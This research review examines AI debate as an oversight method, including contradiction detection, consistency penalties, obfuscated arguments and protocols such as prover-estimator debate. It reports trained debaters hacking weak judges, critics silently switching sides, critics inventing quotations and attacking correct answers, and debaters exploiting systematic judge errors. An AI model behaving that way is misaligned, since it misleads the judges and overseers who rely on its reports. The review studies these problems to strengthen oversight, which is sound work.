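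Both findings can be true if one contradiction is weak evidence about a speaker but several are stronger evidence. A judge would then need a count of contradictions as well as a single striking example, which is a reason to keep a complete record.

None of this research involves a speaker with an assigned answer. Witnesses are trying to remember an event, and their contradictions often come from how memory works. AI debaters can reread the transcript, and one of them has to defend a false answer, so their contradictions could be better or worse evidence than a witness's.

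### Judge accuracy as indirect evidence

Most experiments on AI debate measure how often judges pick the right answer. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The judges may have caught dishonest debaters in contradictions, but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

Suppose that the debater defending the false answer contradicts itself in 10% of debates, and that any judge who notices picks the other side. Judges could then reach 57.6% accuracy overall without noticing any contradictions, or by noticing all of them and being right in only 52.9% of the remaining debates (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.529 ≈ 0.576).

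Judges can do better for many other reasons; for example, a debater may tell them a decisive fact. Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier work suggests that this is often how debate helps. They note that in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

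Judges' earlier opinions matter too. Carro and colleagues compared judges who started with true beliefs about a topic with those who started with false ones, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) had done. After some debates, they also asked judges about a different part of the same topic, which might separate learning a fact from spotting a debater's mistake. For example, a judge might read about US policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about an airliner that crashed in 2000.

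A judge who had learned that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on the new question, while one who had only caught a debater in a contradiction about US policy might not. Accuracy on the new questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

Judges' accuracy can also depend on who speaks first. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit went first, and 41% of the time when that debater went second. The gap was larger in debates without tricks (75% and 32%). Changing the order of speeches could therefore affect accuracy more than any plausible improvement in noticing contradictions would.

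Judges' confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they are right either. Carro and colleagues found that highly confident judges were more often right after a debate, but Liu and colleagues found that the most confident judges were right less than half the time. The illusion of knowing might explain some of that confidence, since a judge who has missed a contradiction may think the argument made perfect sense.

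Noticing more contradictions could make judges less accurate. If the honest debater contradicts itself by mistake and the dishonest one stays consistent, a judge who notices the contradiction may choose the wrong side. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether judges notice a contradiction, which debater made it and whether it changes the verdict.

### Would an aid help?

None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of a commitment store on a judge's verdict, or compares judges who have a list of claims, an argument map or a cross-examination record with judges who have only the transcript. The closest result for AI models is from Lewis and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, in which adding a store of claims to the transcript helped four weaker models find contradictions. But those models were looking for contradictions and did not have to choose a winner.

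Research with people gives some idea of which aids might work, and general warnings have often failed to help. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 mock jurors a murder trial in which the eyewitness identification was either weak or strong. Some jurors heard a standard instruction, and others heard a new one about the limits of eyewitness memory. The new instruction made jurors more doubtful in general (the odds of a conviction were 2.55 times as high with the standard one), but no better at telling weak identifications from strong ones.

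A notice that AI debaters often contradict themselves could have the same effect. Judges might trust both debaters less without getting better at telling which one to believe.

More detailed advice doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Helm and Chen gave some people a traditional warning that a confident witness may be wrong, and gave others figures for how often witnesses are right at different levels of confidence. They found no evidence that either instruction helped. People tended to be more accurate when they relied on what witnesses had said instead of inferring from things like how detailed the testimony was. This is only a correlation, but it is mildly encouraging for a tool that shows judges a debater's exact words.

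Repeating earlier information isn't enough to make readers notice that a later sentence contradicts it. In Frick and Schüler's first experiment, a picture sometimes illustrated the detail that was later contradicted. Readers caught 58% of the contradictions with the picture and 56% without it, which is not a significant difference. In two further experiments, readers missed more contradictions when the original detail appeared only in a picture than when both statements were in the text. Designers should be careful about replacing a debater's sentences with a diagram, because judges may find it harder to compare prose with a diagram than with other prose.

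The aids with the best results direct attention to a specific conflict, as the explicit questions did for readers in Singer and colleagues' experiment and the defence lawyer did for Berman's mock jurors. In a debate, the opponent or a program could quote both conflicting statements. Cross-examination also gives the judge quotations, but Barnes and colleagues did not test cross-examination in a controlled comparison.

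Effective prompts can also mislead judges, who may trust a false alarm. The jurors who lost confidence in the witness over new details were reacting to an inconsistency that the lawyer had made sound serious. If a program misread Ann and told the judge that she had contradicted herself, the judge could similarly lose confidence in her. The program would be safer if it asked a neutral question, such as whether the two quotations can both be true, and showed the surrounding sentences.

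Liu and colleagues suggest that judges use a checklist to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner. It could also include a question about each debater's consistency. They note that checklists have made court decisions less variable, but they did not test one in their debates.

Another option is to use several judges. If each of three judges independently had a 57% chance of noticing a contradiction, at least one would notice it about 92% of the time (1 − 0.43³ ≈ 0.92). But if the judges only voted, the contradiction would decide the verdict only when at least two of them noticed it, which would happen about 60% of the time. To get the full benefit, a judge who noticed the contradiction would have to tell the others.

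A judge who notices a contradiction might not convince the other judges. In Carro and colleagues' deliberating panels that lacked diversity, judges who began in the minority with the right answer gave it up more often than judges who began in the minority with the wrong answer corrected theirs. The pattern was reversed in diverse panels. A shared commitment store could help, because a judge could quote the two conflicting statements instead of relying on persuasion.

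### How to test a commitment store

Researchers could take debates with known answers and plant one contradiction in each, placing it on the honest side in half of them. One group of judges would see only the transcript. A second group would also see each debater's commitment store, and a third would get an alert quoting the conflicting entries. Some alerts would have to be false, to test whether judges check the quotations or just trust the program.

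The researchers should then ask judges which statements conflicted, as well as who won. Counting the contradictions judges find would take far fewer judges than measuring the accuracy of their verdicts. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a study would need about 105 judges per group to show that a store raised detection from 57% to 75%. It would need about 1,550 per group to show that the store raised accuracy from 52% to 57%.

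## Would penalising inconsistency make debaters more honest?

A penalty for contradictions would probably make AI debaters more consistent, but whether it made them more honest would depend on how it was designed. If admitting a mistake were penalised as heavily as hiding one, honest debaters who corrected themselves would be penalised, while liars with coherent stories would escape. If the program that checks for contradictions often flagged ones that weren't there, debaters would do best by saying very little. None of the training experiments described below used such a penalty, although one of them produced debaters that contradicted themselves.

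### Four debaters and their payoffs

Suppose a win is worth 100 points, so that a debater who wins 55% of its debates averages 55. Four debaters face the same mix of opponents:

- The honest debater defends the true answer, makes one mistake per debate and openly retracts it. It wins 55% of the time.
- The consistent liar defends a false answer and never contradicts itself. It wins 50%.
- The vague debater avoids definite claims and makes half as many statements as the others. It wins 53%.
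- The silent shifter goes back on one commitment per debate without admitting it. It wins 60%.

A program checks each commitment store and catches 80% of silent shifts. It also raises false alarms, each of which carries the same penalty as a silent shift. The program compares statements in pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of statements, so the vague debater gets a quarter as many false alarms as the others. These figures are all illustrative.

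| Penalty | Honest | Liar | Vague | Shifter | Who does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 50 | 53 | 60 | Shifter |
| 10 points for any change of position, open or silent | 45 | 50 | 53 | 52 | Vague |
| 10 points for silent shifts only | 55 | 50 | 53 | 52 | Honest |
| The same, with 0.2 false alarms per debate | 53 | 48 | 52.5 | 50 | Honest |
| The same, with 0.6 false alarms per debate | 49 | 44 | 51.5 | 46 | Vague |

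The second row shows the danger of treating all changes of position alike. The honest debater comes last because the program always detects its retractions but misses some silent shifts. If there are no false alarms, the honest debater scores better than the vague one only if the penalty for a retraction is less than 2 points, and better than the liar only if it is less than 5.

The penalty for a silent shift also has a lower limit. If retraction carries no penalty, the penalty for a silent shift must exceed 6.25 points, because the shifter starts 5 points ahead and the program catches 80% of silent shifts (0.8 × 6.25 = 5).

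False alarms limit how large the penalty can be. With a penalty of P points and f false alarms per debate, the honest debater beats the vague one if 55 − Pf is more than 53 − Pf/4, so Pf must be less than about 2.7. Since P has to be more than 6.25, f has to be less than about 0.43. The two-stage method that Sami and colleagues tested on workplace policies was estimated to produce 0.6 false alarms in a 20-turn debate, and at that rate no penalty puts the honest debater first. A three-turn debate has far fewer pairs of statements to compare, so a penalty is more likely to work there.

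The program may also mistake an open retraction for a silent shift. If it made this mistake one time in five, the honest debater would lose another 2 points on average and only tie with the vague debater in the third row.

Telling the judge to vote against any debater who contradicts itself might instead lead the judge to reject the right answer, since a contradiction shows only that one of two statements is false. With a separate penalty, the judge could still base the verdict on which answer is right. If the penalty points went to the opponent to keep the game zero-sum, debaters would have a reason to make false accusations, so those would need to be penalised too.

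### Coherent lies, vague answers and honest corrections

Penalising inconsistency can help the honest debater by stopping a liar from changing its story after the opponent finds a flaw, even though a coherent falsehood passes every consistency check. The table leaves out this effect because it keeps the win rates fixed. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater won more often when the liar had to name its digit in advance. Being held to its story might hurt a liar less when it argues in words, because it can be vague.

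One way to discourage vagueness is to record refusals. Barnes and colleagues suggest barring a debater from using a claim as a premise if it earlier declined to say whether the claim was true. Suppose Ann, who is defending the change to the shop's code, won't say whether the list of orders can be empty. She then can't use the premise that the list always has a first order to argue that the new line is safe. If this rule cut the vague debater's win rate from 53% to 45%, the honest debater would come first even with 0.6 false alarms per debate (49 points against 43.5).

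Honest debaters sometimes don't know whether a claim is true, so the rule could hurt them too. The debate protocol could let them state a probability instead, as in the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A debater who gave a claim a 60% chance could still use it later, but not as though it were certain.

The most serious of the three objections is that penalties discourage honest corrections, because a debater penalised for admitting mistakes will learn to defend them. Penalising silent shifts more than open retractions solves most of this problem, but if retractions carry no penalty, a dishonest debater can try one false claim after another and drop each when the opponent refutes it. Designers could leave the first retraction unpenalised and increase the penalty with each one after that. The research on witnesses gives some support for this, since a single inconsistency seems to be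 weak evidence about a speaker and several may be stronger. Retractions could also carry a smaller penalty if they come before the opponent objects, which would reward debaters for finding their own mistakes.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Making a dishonest debater keep its commitments doesn't help if its opponent can't find what is wrong with them. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater gives a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can tell where. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) credits Barnes with identifying the problem in 2020.

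For example, let N be the product of two huge prime numbers. A quick test can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater says that N is prime because it has no factors between 2 and some number X, and none between X and the square root of N. One of these two claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor N to know which, and could lose by attacking the wrong one.

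The two claims are compatible, so the dishonest debater's commitment store contains no contradiction. The checking program could derive one only by factoring N itself. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because copies of the dishonest debater can't identify the false claim.

In this example, the judge could run the test and ignore the argument, but most subjects have no such test. The honest debater's case may be just as long, and the dishonest debater can say that it probably contains a mistake too. The judge then has two long arguments whose steps nearly all look right. If one has a single false step among 100, checking ten at random will find it only 10% of the time.

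### Making a debater put a number on every step

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, is designed so that nobody has to locate the flaw. Guan and Hou describe the steps:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong.
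4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough to check directly.

A simplified payoff shows why a dishonest prover gains nothing on average by hiding a flaw. Suppose the prover gives 100 steps, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives every step a 99% chance of being true. The prover then picks a step, earning 1 minus the estimate if the step is true and losing the estimate if it is false. It has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so its expected payoff is zero.

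An honest prover with 100 true steps would gain 0.01 every time, which is barely better. And if the conclusion needs all 100 steps and the estimator's doubts about them are independent, the estimator gives it a probability of only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), even though every step is true. The protocol therefore assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. It also assumes that someone can prove the claim by breaking it down into checkable pieces, and that the estimator has learned to respond well to the prover. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adds that the estimator may need more computation than the prover, but only by a polynomial factor. It also notes that the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable, which is safe but not useful.

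The October 2026 protocol by Li, Xun and colleagues also requires stability but is simpler. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim for the next round. A person judges the final subclaim.

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17. Even without knowing where the errors are, Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by picking one of the 66 at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead point out how fragile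 her argument is.

The fragility measure ρ is about 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the claim. If the debate goes d levels deep, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, and the debaters repeat the debate until a lie is likely enough to be caught. With three levels, the probability is at least 1 in 64 per debate, whereas a full search with 99 subclaims at each level would cover 970,299 of them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only for verdicts. The guarantee assumes that those verdicts are correct and that both sides agree on how the subclaims settle the main claim. Alice also can't win with a true claim if her only argument for it is fragile.

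Both protocols make a debater take a position on every subclaim before it knows which one the other side will choose. This resembles cross-examination, which works by questioning copies of the debater that don't know what comes later. But the protocols don't replace cross-examination. Buhl and colleagues point out that a prover could define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each one is true and the argument still fails. If people judge only the final subclaims, nobody sees both definitions. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate would not. A store that recorded each definition and applied it to every subclaim might also help.

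Guan and Hou tried to train models to play the prover and the estimator, using reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They started with a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's guesses were close to 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, but their models were very small, so larger ones might do better. They did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments.

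### What happens when models train on debate

The early training experiments measured whether training debaters helped the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a model debate copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater had a 50% chance of having to defend a wrong answer. They trained the model on pairs of speeches, making it more likely to give the one that a judge model preferred. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the judge's accuracy improved by about 4%.

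More recent work lets the model choose its own answer and measures whether those answers improve. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B. One copy (the proposer) wrote a solution and another (the critic) criticised it. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer replied and the critic made the final argument. The judge was usually a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's reward depended on the judge accepting the solution, and the critic's on the judge rejecting it.

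The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training without a critic, but not as well as training that used the correct answers. These results come from a single random seed. Meanwhile, the judge got worse. In the longer version, it began rejecting many correct solutions after about 50 training steps, because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language, even correct ones.

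The critic also learned to change sides, writing in its first turn that the solution "appears correct" and in its last turn that it was wrong. This looks like a learned silent shift, and is the clearest sign so far that training can produce one. It would be easy to detect with a commitment store, because the critic first accepted a statement and then explicitly denied it.

A penalty for silent shifts would discourage this, but might not make the critic honest. The critic could stay consistent by attacking the solution from the start. If open retraction carried no penalty, the critic could also keep its strategy and add a sentence retracting its earlier praise. The judge would then see the change, but a weak judge might still be persuaded by the last speech. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides give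 their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or whether new forms of exploitation would keep appearing.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization*, by Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), studies the same pressures without training, by having the model write several responses and keeping the best one. Choosing among ten responses was enough to raise accuracy by 20% to 40%, and in some cases to show exploitation of the judge. Optimising the critic as well added little, so a better-trained critic may not always help.

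The most encouraging results come from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is awarded, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers. The team trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the main experiment, one copy of the trained model wrote a solution and another wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solution, its writer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both could lose points for incorrect formatting, and the critic could also lose points for exceeding a word limit.

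| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the final answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The more important difference came later in training, when the model without a critic learned to sway the judge, so its reward went up while its accuracy fell. Accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. That matters because nobody can tell when to stop training without having the correct answers.

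The success depended on the word limit. In earlier tests without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. But word limits also stop critics from explaining subtle mistakes properly. A penalty for contradictions could work alongside word limits, or it could give the critic another reason to say less.

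### What these rewards mean for consistency

None of these experiments rewarded consistency. Doing so would have made little difference in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, because each player spoke only once. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of debate on code and logic problems, and that further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. They didn't train the models, and more rounds may be useful in training. But if one critique is usually enough, debaters will rarely have a chance to contradict an earlier turn, and a commitment store will be of little use.

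Longer debates may still be worthwhile when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by limiting its reasoning, but nearly made up for the loss by adding a third turn in which the solution's writer replied. In the two-turn debates with this judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. A record of each player's exact words would expose invented quotations immediately, even though they aren't contradictions.

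Their results also suggest that telling debaters to be consistent won't be enough. They instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but although it often conceded early in training, it rarely did later, because conceding lost it points. Training also taught the solution's writer to give right answers, although they had told it to give wrong ones. An instruction to keep one's commitments could also lose its effect unless the reward supports it. Training also seems to remove the concessions that a commitment store would record, so after training most entries may be claims.

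Testing a reward for consistency need not be expensive. Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps of 512 debates each cost about $250. Their longer version of the debate would be a good place to start, because the critic already changes sides in it.

### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

With a consistency penalty, the program that decides what counts as a contradiction becomes a second judge, and debaters will learn in training to exploit its mistakes too. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, but systematic mistakes don't, because a debater that finds a kind of false claim that judges usually accept will get more reward by making more claims of that kind. The tricks that Liu and colleagues tested on human judges moved verdicts by more than the 5 points separating the honest debater from the liar in the payoff table.

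Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed how systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a varied jury might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues also stress that judges have to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer the debate towards, not just on average. A judge who is right about 95% of ordinary claims may be wrong about most of those a trained debater picks. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses changes to debate protocols that would partly address this problem.

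In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, when human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after the debate. Juries of AI models gained little, and seven models were no better than three. Discussion helped seven-model juries only when they were diverse, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so adding more copies mostly repeats the same mistakes. The debaters weren't trained to exploit these judges, so the tests don't show how juries would perform against debaters that were.

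The same advice applies to the program that checks for contradictions. Training could teach a debater to exploit the weakness that Sami and colleagues found, in which a model misses contradictions between statements that seem to be about different situations. The 80% detection rate assumed in the payoff table might then be accurate at the start of training and far too high by the end. Designers would have to keep measuring the detection rate during training, using contradictions that people had found without the program's help.
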